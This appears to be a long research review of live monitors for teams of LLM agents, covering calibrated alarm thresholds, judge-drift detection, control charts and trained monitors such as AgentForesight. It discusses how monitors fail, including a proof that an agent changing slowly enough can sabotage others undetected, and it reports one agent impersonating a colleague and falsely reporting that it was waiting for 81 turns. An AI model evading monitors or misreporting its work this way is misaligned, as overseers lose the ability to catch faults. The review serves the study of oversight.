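Most scores have no known average to test against. A company can instead set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on earlier conversations it knows to be sound and seeing how high the scores go.

Sadhuka and colleagues combine calibration with betting. A judge or another scoring model rates each step of an agent's work. From runs with known outcomes, the method then learns how much more typical the ratings so far are of failed runs than of successful ones. Suppose that 60 per cent of earlier runs succeeded, and that a simple classifier looks at the first five ratings of a new run and gives it a 10 per cent chance of success. The ratio is

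(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 13.5.

With the true probabilities, this ratio is an e-process, and on average it grows faster in failing runs than any other e-process. With estimated probabilities, Ville's limit no longer strictly applies, and a version that relied on it exceeded its target false alarm rate on two datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore record the highest ratio reached in each successful run and set the threshold so that, with high probability, no more than the permitted share of successful runs would cross it. Because each maximum covers a whole run, this method accounts for repeated checks and any dependence between steps.

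The procedure needs at least 116 sound runs to guarantee a false alarm rate of 5 per cent if it divides up the possible errors as Sadhuka and colleagues do. With fewer, it sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm.

One test used questions that require combining several facts. With a permitted false alarm rate of 40 per cent, the method caught 78 per cent of failing runs and raised false alarms in 31 per cent of successful ones. Calibrating a threshold on the latest rating alone caught 36 per cent, with false alarms in 12 per cent. Using the raw ratings as probabilities caught 84 per cent, but with false alarms in 60 per cent. Few companies would accept false alarms in 31 per cent of successful runs, so the comparison between the three approaches is more informative than the individual figures.

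Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simpler method that raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a single threshold. If there are n sound conversations for calibration and the candidate threshold raises false alarms in f of them, the rule picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(f + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the permitted rate.

With 99 sound conversations and a permitted rate of 5 per cent, f can be at most four. The rule keeps the rate at 5 per cent on average over possible calibration sets, so a company with an unlucky set may have a higher rate. A stricter version of the rule limits that risk.

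On mathematical problems and harmful conversations, the single threshold did about as well as Sadhuka and colleagues' method and raised its alarms earlier. However, Schirmer and colleagues measure delay as the share of the text that had appeared by the time of the alarm, not as the time since something went wrong, and they average it only over the failures each monitor caught. A monitor that catches only obvious early failures will therefore look fast, and on the mathematical problems the slower monitors did catch more failures.

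All calibrated thresholds assume that a new conversation comes from the same source as those used for calibration. More precisely, they assume exchangeability, which means that the new conversation could swap places with any of the others without changing the probabilities. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a monitor calibrated on agents running one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised false alarms in 75 per cent of healthy runs of another, Llama 3.1 8B, although the tasks and tools matched. Its scores separated healthy from failing Llama runs no better than chance, but separated them well after recalibration on that model. A company that replaces the model behind its purchasing agents should therefore expect to collect new healthy conversations and recalibrate the monitor before it can trust the threshold.

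### When the judge changes

A provider can update a model without notice, so the company may not know that it has changed. If that model is the judge, the scores may fall even though the agents are working as well as before, and rolling back the agents would achieve nothing. But if the agents really have got worse and the company blames the judge, the fault will remain.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors to tell a change in the judge from a decline in the monitored system. Anchors are fixed items that people have scored once and that the current judge scores again at regular intervals. A decline in the monitored system can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge has changed.

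One e-process tracks the system's new output and another tracks the anchors. The anchor process has two bettors for each scoring criterion, one betting that the judge has become more generous and the other that it has become harsher. With five criteria there are ten bettors, so to keep their combined false alarm rate at 10 per cent, the monitor should raise an alarm only when one of them reaches 100 units instead of 10.

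If only the system's alarm goes off, the verdict is "system". If the anchors' alarm goes off before the system's alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the verdict is "judge". This waiting period, called the guard window, is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the system's scores, so the system's alarm may go off first.

Li tested the method on two collections of 1,498 items each, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. For each collection, Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The judge was a Gemini model. In one test, a different Gemini version replaced it and gave scores at most 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, Li told the original model to mark more strictly, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.23.

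With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items, the method detected the more generous judge in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. It never attributed the change to the system. Li acknowledges that this is partly because the system's monitor reacts only to falling scores, which a generous judge doesn't produce.

The strict judge is the harder test. Li ran it on 120 streams per collection, half of which also included a real decline in the system. With a guard window of 300 items, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of the 120 streams of chatbot answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. (The abstract gives the second figure as 240 out of 240, but the table covers 120 streams.) Li counts "judge" as correct even when the system has also declined, reasoning that nobody can trust the system's scores until somebody has checked the judge. But a company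 that stopped at that verdict would miss a real fault.

The result also depends on having enough anchors. One test used an artificially harsh judge, a guard window of 50 items, only 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items. In 60 streams of chatbot answers, only the judge had changed, but the method attributed the change to the system in 48 of them.

Li compared the anchors' e-process with the common practice of testing a rolling window of recent scores at the 5 per cent level after every observation. The rolling test raised false alarms in 75 per cent of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67 per cent of unchanged streams of summaries, against 3 per cent for the e-process in both. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, also kept false alarms low, at 8 and 3 per cent, with a threshold calibrated on 60 unchanged streams. But it detected the more generous judge in only 8 per cent of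 the streams of chatbot answers and 40 per cent of the streams of summaries, while the e-process detected it in 97 and 83 per cent. These detection rates don't count alarms raised before the change.

Detection with this guarantee is slow. The e-process took a median of about 500 items, or roughly 100 rescored anchors, to detect the more generous judge, and the full method cost about 64 per cent as much as having the strong judge score every item. Li's items are also separate answers rather than turns in a conversation. For agent discussions, a company could use prefixes of old conversations as anchors, such as the supplier exchange up to turn 6, with a human verdict on each. It would rescore them across all its traffic, because no single discussion lasts long enough. The anchors would also need new human verdicts if the company changed its definition of giving way.

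### Conversations with no normal period

Li's streams have 300 items of normal behaviour before anything changes, and the anchors' baseline was known before monitoring began. A conversation may have no normal period. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three models keep track of budgets, stocks and similar records through dialogues of 100 turns. A program supplied the events and questions, and every question had an exact answer. Each model completed 30 dialogues, some with questions of steady difficulty and others with questions that became harder at set turns. The experiment tested models individually, not in teams.

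When the models worked from the full dialogue history, they answered about 60 per cent of the first five questions correctly, but only about 10 per cent of those after turn 20. Accuracy fell even in the dialogues where the questions stayed easy, which were meant to provide the detectors' baseline. In most set-ups, no accuracy threshold could keep false alarms at 5 per cent. Detectors that used other measures, such as the consistency or coherence of answers, found at most 11 per cent of the scheduled changes within 33 turns. In one model, the similarity of repeated answers rose as accuracy fell, so the measure itself also contributed to the poor detection.

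In a separate set of dialogues, the models received a correct summary of the records at each turn instead of the history, which removed the early collapse. Accuracy then followed the difficulty of the questions, but the detectors still missed most of the changes. A CUSUM on average accuracy over the last 20 turns, with settings developed on one model, detected the change in 6 of 18 dialogues with a change for the second model and 1 of 18 for the third. This was partly because the monitor needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. Some changes came at turn 34.

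In a later check, Şenol standardised each dialogue's scores against its own first 30 turns and dropped the window. This version detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changing dialogues for each model. But it used the correct answers, which a live monitor wouldn't have. For one model, it also raised alarms in 3 of 12 steady dialogues. The same detector found 5 to 8 of the 18 changing dialogues when applied to coherence, which needs no correct answers.

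Short streams also contain little evidence. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time. Şenol calculates that a single test on a window of 20 answers, with a false alarm probability of 5 per cent, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop only if accuracy falls by at least 24 percentage points. If the monitor repeats the test at every turn from 34 to 100 and divides the 5 per cent among the tests, the drop has to be at least 38 points. In simulations of the actual detectors, it had to be about 50 points, but the changes in Şenol's data were between 10 and 30.

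### Dependence and normal agreement

Agent discussions also violate the standard methods' assumption that scores are independent, because an agent that took a position in one turn usually still holds it in the next. If each score has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional turn, the average of 20 scores is only about as informative as the average of three independent ones.

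Dependence can also make the betting game unfair. Suppose disagreement in sound conversations averages 0.40 but alternates between long stretches at 0.50 and long stretches at 0.30. In a low stretch, the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of 1.15 each turn and passes 20 after 22 turns, although nothing unusual has happened. Ville's inequality doesn't apply here because it requires an expected disagreement of 0.40 given everything so far, and in a low stretch the expected value is 0.30.

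The other assumption is that normal behaviour stays the same, but a healthy discussion normally moves towards agreement. In the CUSUM example, disagreement fell from 0.40 to 0.20 and the alarm went off after four turns. It would also have gone off if the agents had reached agreement by exchanging good evidence. Many of Gao's groups that shared explanations agreed on the right staffing numbers, and a monitor with a fixed baseline could have flagged them for agreeing.

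### Building a better baseline

A monitor can compare a discussion with other discussions at the same turn instead of with its own beginning. Suppose sound discussions have an average disagreement of 0.50 at turn 2 and 0.20 at turn 6, with a standard deviation of 0.10 at both. A disagreement of 0.20 is then three standard deviations below average at turn 2 but average at turn 6. This method also works for short conversations, because the baseline exists before the first message.

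Sadhuka and colleagues do something similar by fitting a separate classifier for every step. Schirmer and colleagues use a single threshold for all steps, which they consider a limitation, and suggest a threshold for each step as future work. Their single threshold still did about as well, but their scores came from models trained to judge correctness or safety. A disagreement score that falls in every healthy discussion would probably benefit more from adjusting for the step.

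Şenol instead averages several dialogues at the same turn. In the simulations, averaging six dialogues reduced the smallest detectable drop from about 50 points to 20, and averaging 18 reduced it to 10. With the real dialogues, averaging groups of six detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both models tested. But there were only two groups of steady dialogues per model, and one of the four set off a false alarm. Even two groups without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 78 per cent. Averaging also finds only faults that many conversations share, such as a bad update. It could show that compliance agents have started giving way more often, but not that a particular agent gave way over Alder.

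Xie proposes handling dependence by modelling each score given the conversation so far and looking for a change in that relationship. The article argues for this without reporting experiments, but Dubey's monitor works on the same principle. A small network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the measurements for an agent's next step, including its wording and use of tools. A CUSUM then adds up the prediction errors. In the low stretch of the betting example, such a model would predict 0.30, so a score of 0.30 would produce little or no error.

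In Dubey's tests, the monitor's advantage over a method that looked at each step separately was larger when runs continued longer after the fault. It caught 9 percentage points more failures when at most three steps remained and 40 points more when at least nine did. On an outside collection of agent runs, where 61 per cent of failures ended within three steps of onset, it caught only about 5 per cent of failures at a permitted false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Most of what happened in Alder's case would also fit within three steps. A conditional model can also learn to treat failures as normal. If agents in the supposedly healthy runs often drop sound objections under pressure, the model will predict that too and report no error when it happens.

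Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt a tool from factory quality control. A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves the band

average ± k × standard deviation,

where both values come from a reference period and k is often 2 or 3. The reference period can be fixed at the beginning or move along with the process.

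Helm and colleagues simulated five agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, that asked one another questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The researchers reduced the differences among all the agents' answers to a single number per time step. The chart repeatedly raised alarms during normal learning when its reference period was fixed at steps 100 to 300, but the measurement stayed mostly within the band when the reference period always covered the latest 200 steps.

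The moving baseline could miss gradual changes. From step 400, one agent began to answer some questions with a meaningless phrase, eventually 75 per cent of the time. When the agent took 10 steps to reach that level, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the band moved along with the change and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy declined and did not recover. Helm and colleagues also prove that, for any adaptive chart of this kind, an agent that changes slowly enough can shift the others by any amount below a certain ceiling without detection. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow sabotage.

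A moving baseline can also keep a CUSUM from detecting a slow fall in disagreement. Suppose disagreement falls from 0.40 by 0.01 a turn. With a fixed baseline of 0.40, the CUSUM raises an alarm at the fifteenth turn. If the baseline is instead the average of the previous ten turns, it is never more than 0.055 above the current value. After subtracting the allowance of 0.05, each turn adds at most 0.005 to the sum, so disagreement reaches zero long before the sum reaches the alarm threshold of 0.50.

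These charts are not yet ready for monitoring a live discussion. A reference period of 200 steps is longer than most conversations between agents, and the measurement comes from asking every agent the same questions at each step, not from reading their messages. Helm and colleagues also calculated it from all the time steps together, so each point on the chart depended partly on data from later steps. A live version would have to set the calculation in advance.

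## How well do live monitors catch errors in teams of agents?

Researchers have mostly tested live monitors on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical problems, programming exercises and factual questions. The labels in these tests mark mistakes in the work, such as a wrong calculation or a badly reported search result, not the turn at which an agent gave way to the others. Even an excellent score is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would flag turn 6 of the supplier exchange.

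### Scoring an alarm

Suppose an agent makes an error in turn 6, and after turn 9 the monitor raises an alarm that attributes the error to turn 5. The monitor has detected that the run went wrong, but it flagged the wrong turn and was three turns late. The common scores measure only some of these results.

Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the monitor names exactly the labelled turn. Exact-step F1, the main score that Zhang and colleagues use for their monitor, AgentForesight, also penalises needless alarms. If C is the number of failed runs in which the monitor names the right turn, N the number of failed runs and A the number of alarms, then

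F1 = 2C / (N + A).

If 100 runs fail and the monitor raises 80 alarms, 60 of which identify the right turn, the score is 120/180, or 0.67. The score reaches 1 only if the monitor identifies the right turn in every failed run and raises no other alarms.

Another score is the average distance between the turn the monitor names and the labelled turn. It covers only the failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm, so a monitor can improve its score by not raising alarms in difficult cases. On mathematical problems, one version of AgentForesight had an average distance of 0.03 turns, compared with 0.96 for the final version. The final version still had the better F1 (77 against 64, out of 100) because the other version raised very few alarms.

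These scores only compare the turn that the monitor identifies with the labelled turn, so they don't penalise late alarms. A monitor that waited until turn 40 and then correctly identified turn 6 would get a perfect score.

Researchers who look for early signs of depression in people's online posts have a measure for this. In the early risk detection error, which David Losada and Fabio Crestani proposed in 2016, a correct alarm after k messages costs

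1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)),

where o is the number of messages at which the cost reaches one half. If o is 5, a correct alarm costs 0.12 after three messages, 0.50 after five and 0.88 after seven. A missed case costs 1, so a very late alarm is almost as bad as none. The count starts at the person's first message, which would be unfair to a monitor of agents. If the error came in turn 50, even an instant alarm would cost nearly 1. For agents, k should count from the onset, and o should depend on how soon the damage is done. In the supplier exchange, the order goes out one turn after the compliance agent gives way.

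### What the labelled turn means

To compute any of these scores, somebody has to decide which turn was at fault. The best-known collection of such labels is Who&When. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection's 184 failed runs. Software assembled the teams for 126 of them, and a hand-built team, in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer and a coder, produced the other 58. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. AgenTracer, a later project, produced such labels automatically by replaying runs with changes and by inserting errors into them, and then trained a model to find the errors in finished runs.

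The usual target is the decisive error, and Zhang and colleagues give it a formula. In words, it selects

the smallest k for which some correct turn in place of turn k, followed by some possible continuation, leads to success.

Read literally, the formula can select the first turn of almost any run, because it doesn't require the original turn to have been wrong. Suppose a team works correctly for five turns and makes a mistake in turn 6. If turn 1 is replaced with another correct turn, some continuation will lead to the right answer. The condition therefore holds at k = 1, and since the formula takes the smallest k, it attributes the failure to turn 1. In the supplier exchange, it would attribute the failure to the price agent's proposal of Alder, because the team might have bought from Birch if that agent had proposed Birch.

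The explanation printed below the formula instead describes the earliest step whose error no continuation could repair. This avoids blaming turn 1, but it is probably too strict, because a language model may write something different each time it runs, and an agent will usually notice the mistake in some continuation. A workable definition would need probabilities. Researchers could re-run the team many times from each turn to find where its chance of success falls most. This still assumes that a single turn is at fault, which may not be true of a gradual social failure.

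The labels in AgentForesight's data come from inserted errors and from the votes of a language model, not from the formula, so this flaw doesn't invalidate them.

### How AgentForesight learned to raise alarms

After every turn, AgentForesight outputs "continue" or "alarm". Its data contains 1,158 sound runs and 1,114 failed ones, 2,272 in total, with an average of 11.5 turns per run. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They solved math problems, wrote code or answered questions that required searching for information. The standard teams had two members, such as one agent that wrote a program and one that tested it, so no majority could form.

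The researchers had inserted the error in roughly 65 per cent of the failed runs. In one coding run, the tester's tool reported that all tests had passed. The researchers rewrote the tester's next message to include a claim of unresolved problems, and the tester then declared the program faulty. They discarded any run in which the team succeeded despite the inserted error.

For the failures that arose naturally, GPT-5.4 read the finished run and the correct answer, then proposed the decisive step, in five separate calls. It checked each proposal in three further calls on four points, such as whether an earlier step was the real cause. A proposal had to pass on all four points in at least two of the three checks. This makes the labels more consistent, but the proposals and checks all come from one model that had access to the run's outcome.

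Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in two stages. First, they showed it 1,902 pairs of prefixes. In each pair, the shorter prefix stopped just before the decisive error and the longer one included it, and the model learned to continue after the one and raise an alarm after the other. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives rewards. It gained a point for correctly letting a sound prefix continue and lost one for a false or missed alarm. For a justified alarm, the reward depended partly on naming the right agent and partly on

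exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance in turns from the labelled error and σ sets how fast the reward shrinks. The first stage alone raised the F1 score from 21 to 36, the second alone raised it to 50, and both together gave 66.

| Exact-step F1 | Mathematics | Coding | Search and other tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 77.4 | 78.9 | 48.7 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.3 | 49.3 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
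| GPT-4.1 | 24.4 | 10.8 | 40.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 10.4 | 38.2 | 14.0 | 21.1 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best of the general models, which received instructions but no training for the task. AgentForesight's lead over it is large in mathematics and coding, where Zhang and colleagues had inserted nearly all the errors, but only 7 points in the third group, where most failures arose naturally. They kept all variants of a run in either the training set or the test set, so AgentForesight can't have memorised the test runs. But it may have learned to recognise inserted errors, because the test runs contain the same kinds as the training runs.

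### Where the difference comes from

In the test, AgentForesight identified the correct turn in 97 of the 163 failed runs (59.5 per cent), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 88 (54.0 per cent). The gap was much wider on the 169 sound runs, where AgentForesight raised 4 false alarms (2.4 per cent) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised 73 (43.2 per cent).

The published F1 scores can be reproduced only if the alarm count, A, includes alarms on sound runs. The definition in the paper's appendix excludes them, which would give scores of about 67 and 58 instead of 66 and 47. Including them is sensible, since needless alarms burden the user, but it means that about half of AgentForesight's 20-point lead comes from raising fewer alarms on sound runs.

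By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised an alarm in 142 of the 163 failed runs and AgentForesight in 125, whichever turn the alarm named. A company that wanted to miss as few failures as possible, and had people to check every alarm, might prefer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the general model.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's false alarm rate of 43 per cent could result from a small chance of error on each turn. If its decisions were independent, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per turn would produce that rate in a run of 11.5 turns. The same calculation gives AgentForesight a 0.2 per cent chance per turn. A threshold calibrated on whole conversations, as in the sequential tests described earlier, might therefore help a general model a good deal. However, the experiment asked the general models only for a verdict, so there were no scores to apply a threshold to.

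### Twenty failures in a thousand conversations

About half of the test runs had failed, whereas the earlier example of false alarms outnumbering justified ones assumed only 20 failures in 1,000 conversations. If the test rates held in that example, AgentForesight would identify the correct turn in about 12 of the 20 failures (59.5 per cent) and raise about 24 false alarms in the 980 sound conversations (2.4 per cent). DeepSeek-V4-Pro would identify the correct turn in about 11 failures and raise 423 false alarms.

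AgentForesight raises about 39 alarms and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 440, including justified alarms that name the wrong turn. Roughly one in three of AgentForesight's alarms identifies the turn containing the error, compared with one in 40 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. One person could read 39 conversations in a day or two, but with 440, the staff would probably soon stop looking carefully, or the company would turn the monitor off.

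The estimate of 24 false alarms is uncertain because it is based on only four false alarms in the test. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 6 per cent, which would mean between 6 and 58 false alarms.

The false-alarm rate is probably also higher in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues kept a successful run only if no tool had failed and a judge model found every turn in line with its goal. Ordinary successful conversations contain mistakes that are later corrected, and three of AgentForesight's four false alarms came from such corrected mistakes. In one of them, a checking tool reported that 13 was not equal to 11. The verifying agent reworked the problem and got 11, and the run ended correctly, but AgentForesight had already attributed an error to the verifier.

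### Alarms that are wrong by one turn

Exact-step scoring can also be too harsh. AgentForesight flagged the wrong step in 28 failed runs, and in 21 of these it was off by one. One run asked whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer was no. The manager agent wrote "Yes" in step 1 without looking anything up and repeated it in step 2. The error is labelled at step 2, so AgentForesight's alarm at step 1 counts as misplaced, even though step 1 was the better place to stop the run. If alarms within one step counted as correct, the monitor would have been right in 118 of the 163 failures, or 72 per cent.

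(The paper's main worked example has the opposite problem. Its text places the decisive error at step 3 and then credits AgentForesight for naming step 5, so one of the two numbers is probably a slip.)

Zhang and colleagues report how long each verdict takes, but not detection delay. AgentForesight needed about 1 second per turn on a powerful graphics processor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model they used over the internet, needed almost 26. Checking a run of average length one turn at a time would take AgentForesight about 12 seconds and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about five minutes. If a team of agents finished in under a minute, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would not yet have judged its third turn.

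On Who&When, whose runs were new to it, AgentForesight reportedly named the right step in 57.7 per cent of cases, compared with 38.1 for GPT-4.1 and 37.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These percentages can't all refer to the same runs. With at most 184 runs, 57.7 per cent (57.69 in the paper) has to be 15 out of 26 or a multiple of it, such as 30 out of 52, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's figure has to be 16 out of 43 or a multiple of that. The most likely explanation is that the percentages leave out runs in which the monitor raised no alarm. If the smallest possible counts are correct, AgentForesight found 15 errors and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 16. The result is therefore poor evidence that the monitor works on unfamiliar teams. Who&When also can't provide a false alarm rate, because it has no error-free runs.

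### Whether live analysis beat hindsight

AgentDebug, one of the methods in the comparison, read each finished run in a single call and still scored only 9.6, the second-lowest result in the test. This doesn't establish that live monitoring works better than analysis after the fact, because the methods also differed in training. AgentDebug ran on Qwen2.5-7B without any training for the task, while AgentForesight is the same model after training on 1,940 labelled runs. AgentDebug's instructions were also written for runs known to have failed, and Zhang and colleagues adapted them so that the model could label a run as sound.

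A fair test would train two copies of the model on the same labels, one on prefixes and one on whole runs. In principle, analysis after the fact can't do much worse than live monitoring in such a test, because AgentForesight would give the same verdicts on a finished run fed to it turn by turn.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *ASCon*. ASCon is a small network that analyses finished runs. It represents each step along with the steps before and after it and the past behaviour of the agent that took it, then picks the most suspicious step. It found the faulty step in 63.3 per cent of 790 failed test runs from an extended version of AgenTracer's data. When Jiang and colleagues removed everything after the faulty step in each run, it found that step in 58.2 per cent. Seeing the later steps seems to have improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

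The paper presents the second experiment as a test of real-time detection, but it leaves out the hardest part of the task. Every run ended at the faulty step, so a program that always blamed the last turn would have been right every time. A live monitor has no signal that an error has just happened, and it must stay silent through all the turns before the error and through every turn of a sound run. The experiment tested neither case, so it could not measure a false alarm rate. The best general model, Qwen3.5-Flash, came within 1.3 points of ASCon, even though its instructions allowed it to answer that nothing had gone wrong.

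### Learning from the outcome alone

Labelling the faulty turn in thousands of runs is expensive. PrefixGuard, by Huang and colleagues, avoids this by using only the final result of each run. To train a monitor that warns of failure within three steps, for example, it labels the last few prefixes of every failed run as dangerous and all other prefixes as safe. The data came from four benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service, skill use and command-line work. The agents ran on 39 models, a far wider variety than in AgentForesight's data.

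Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that about 10 per cent of successful runs should trigger an alarm. Averaged over different warning distances, PrefixGuard then caught between 56 and 93 per cent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two simpler methods caught 81 to 100 per cent on three of the benchmarks, so PrefixGuard was not clearly better at detecting failures. PrefixGuard did warn earlier, with an average lead of 0.15 to 0.39, while the simpler methods mostly raised the alarm just before the run ended, with an average lead of at most 0.12. If these leads are shares of a run's length, PrefixGuard gives about three to eight steps of warning in a 20-step run, and the simpler methods give at most about two.

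Huang and colleagues also compared PrefixGuard with a version that pooled the steps so far without tracking their order. PrefixGuard was better by 2.4 and 0.5 points on two benchmarks and worse by 2.4 and 1.8 points on the other two, so the order of the steps added little to predicting whether a task will fail. Order may matter more for social dynamics, where an objection followed by a withdrawal differs from the same two messages in reverse.

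Outcome labels can also hide faults. Huang and colleagues checked 359 customer-service runs against five rules about how agents should use their tools. The benchmark counted 265 as successful, but in 21 of those the agent had broken a rule. A monitor trained on outcomes learns to treat such runs as sound. It would also learn to treat a team of purchasing agents as sound if they often ignored objections but happened to buy good rubber seals.

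Failed runs are hard to label because their early steps may have been good. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of labelling them, using 2,183 runs by single agents that operate websites. One version of the monitor was trained with every prefix of a failed run labelled dangerous, and the other with prefixes labelled dangerous only from the first serious error that the agent never corrected. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the first version stopped 87 to 93 per cent of successful runs and the second stopped about 28 per cent.

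The fixed threshold causes part of this gap. A monitor that has seen more examples labelled as dangerous gives higher risk scores overall, and a higher threshold would prevent many of its false alarms. Huang and colleagues calibrate theirs for this reason. A test of whether the more expensive labels are worth having would compare how many failures each version catches at the same false alarm rate.

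Pan and colleagues' monitor uses simple signs, such as how often the agent repeats an action or gets an error message. It can also ask the agent ten times what it would do next and measure how much the answers differ. In one run, the agent had to set a date in January 2030. The monitor's risk score crossed the threshold at step 8, when the agent clicked "Previous Month" instead of choosing the year. At step 11, the agent gave seven different things to click on across its ten answers.

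A failure counted as detected if the monitor stopped the run at or after the labelled error and before the end. When the monitor was allowed to stop 20 per cent of successful runs, it detected about 44 per cent of failures. When it was allowed to stop only 5 per cent of successful runs, it detected 23 to 24 per cent of failures. Gemini-3.5-Flash labelled the errors, and in a check on 150 runs, 80 per cent of its labels were within one step of where people had placed theirs.

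| Test | Runs | Source of the labels | Failures caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 332 by teams, half of them sound | Inserted errors and votes by GPT-5.4 | 59.5%, right turn named | 2.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 790 failed runs by teams, cut at the error | Replayed runs and inserted errors | 58.2%, right turn named | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues | Test runs from four benchmarks | Final result only | 56 to 93%, any time before the end | About 10%, by design |
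| Pan and colleagues | 1,576 by single web agents | Gemini-3.5-Flash, partly checked by people | 44%, at or after the error | 20% |

The percentages of failures caught aren't comparable across tests, because each test counts something different. The false alarm rates are easier to compare. Among the 980 sound conversations in the earlier example, a rate of 10 per cent means 98 false alarms and 20 per cent means 196. In the same example, Pan and colleagues' monitor would catch about nine of the 20 failures.

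### Evidence that no agent used

A monitor that only reads a conversation can catch an error only if the text contains evidence of it. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs, nearly all from Who&When. A language model, Claude, followed written rules to trace each error from its origin to the final failure. In 72 per cent of the runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the failure. In 88 per cent of those, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on the contradiction.

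This is encouraging for live monitoring, because the record already contained much of what a monitor would need. The errors also entered early, after 18 per cent of the steps in the median run, and the failures became visible much later. A monitor that recognised an error soon after it entered would have had most of the run to act.

In 31 per cent of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, but the response never removed the error. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would have fixed the error in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

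Claude read the complete runs and knew that they had failed, so the contradictions may have been harder to recognise during the runs. The study also includes no successful runs, so it can't show how often agents ignore contradictory evidence without harm. If this is common, a monitor that raised an alarm at every contradiction would have a high false alarm rate.

The study also casts doubt on the labels used in other tests. In 37 of the 88 runs from Who&When, the origin Claude identified came before the step that people had marked as decisive. Both can be right, because the earliest error isn't always the one that decided the outcome. But exact-step scoring would give no credit to a monitor that raised an alarm at the origin in those runs.

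Wang and colleagues found a more serious problem through a text search, which needs no judgement by a model. They searched all 58 runs by the hand-built team and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, so a monitor that correctly reported the block would be marked wrong.

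They also describe a communication failure in a run from a different source. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A program that tracked unanswered messages might have caught this after a few turns without judging the content of any message.

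### Older models and missing social labels

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models than the ones used in these tests (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also tested, is more recent but no longer among the strongest. Today's best models might well raise fewer false alarms, so the finding that a small trained monitor beats general models may not hold for them. AgentForesight was trained on mistakes made by GPT-5.4-mini, and today's stronger agents may make rarer and less obvious ones.

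In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues ran ASCon on finished conversations from Aegis-Bench, a collection of more than 9,000 runs. Its labels are the closest to social labels in this work, with 14 kinds of error that include ignoring other agents and withholding information they need. ASCon scored 86 out of 100 at finding the faulty agents but only 38 at naming the kind of error, and on runs from Who&When its score for naming the error fell to 7. These scores combine all 14 kinds, most of which concern the task itself, such as skipped tests or repeated steps. None of the 14 describes an agent that drops a correct objection because the others disagree. The closest is reasoning that contradicts an agent's earlier statements, which would apply equally to an agent that changed its mind for a good reason.

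## Can a breakdown be forecast, and does stepping in help?

Labels for social breakdown do exist for conversations between people. Since 2018, researchers have tried to forecast from the opening turns of a civil online discussion whether it will end in a personal attack. They make this forecast before any attack occurs, whereas AgentForesight and similar monitors look for a mistake an agent has already made.

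### Forecasting hostility among people

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task of forecasting a breakdown, using 1,270 discussions among Wikipedia editors that began politely. Half ended in a personal attack. The researchers paired each hostile discussion with a calm one from the same talk page, so that topic alone wouldn't distinguish them. A program that read only the first comment and the first reply picked the hostile discussion in 61.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Human readers were right on 72 per cent of a sample of 100 pairs.

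The program was no less accurate when the attack came late, scoring 67.4 per cent on pairs where it came after the fourth comment. Discussions that turned hostile more often began with direct questions or sentences starting with "you", while calm ones more often began with greetings, thanks and hedges such as "it seems". These are correlations, so adding a greeting to a comment might do nothing to prevent an attack.

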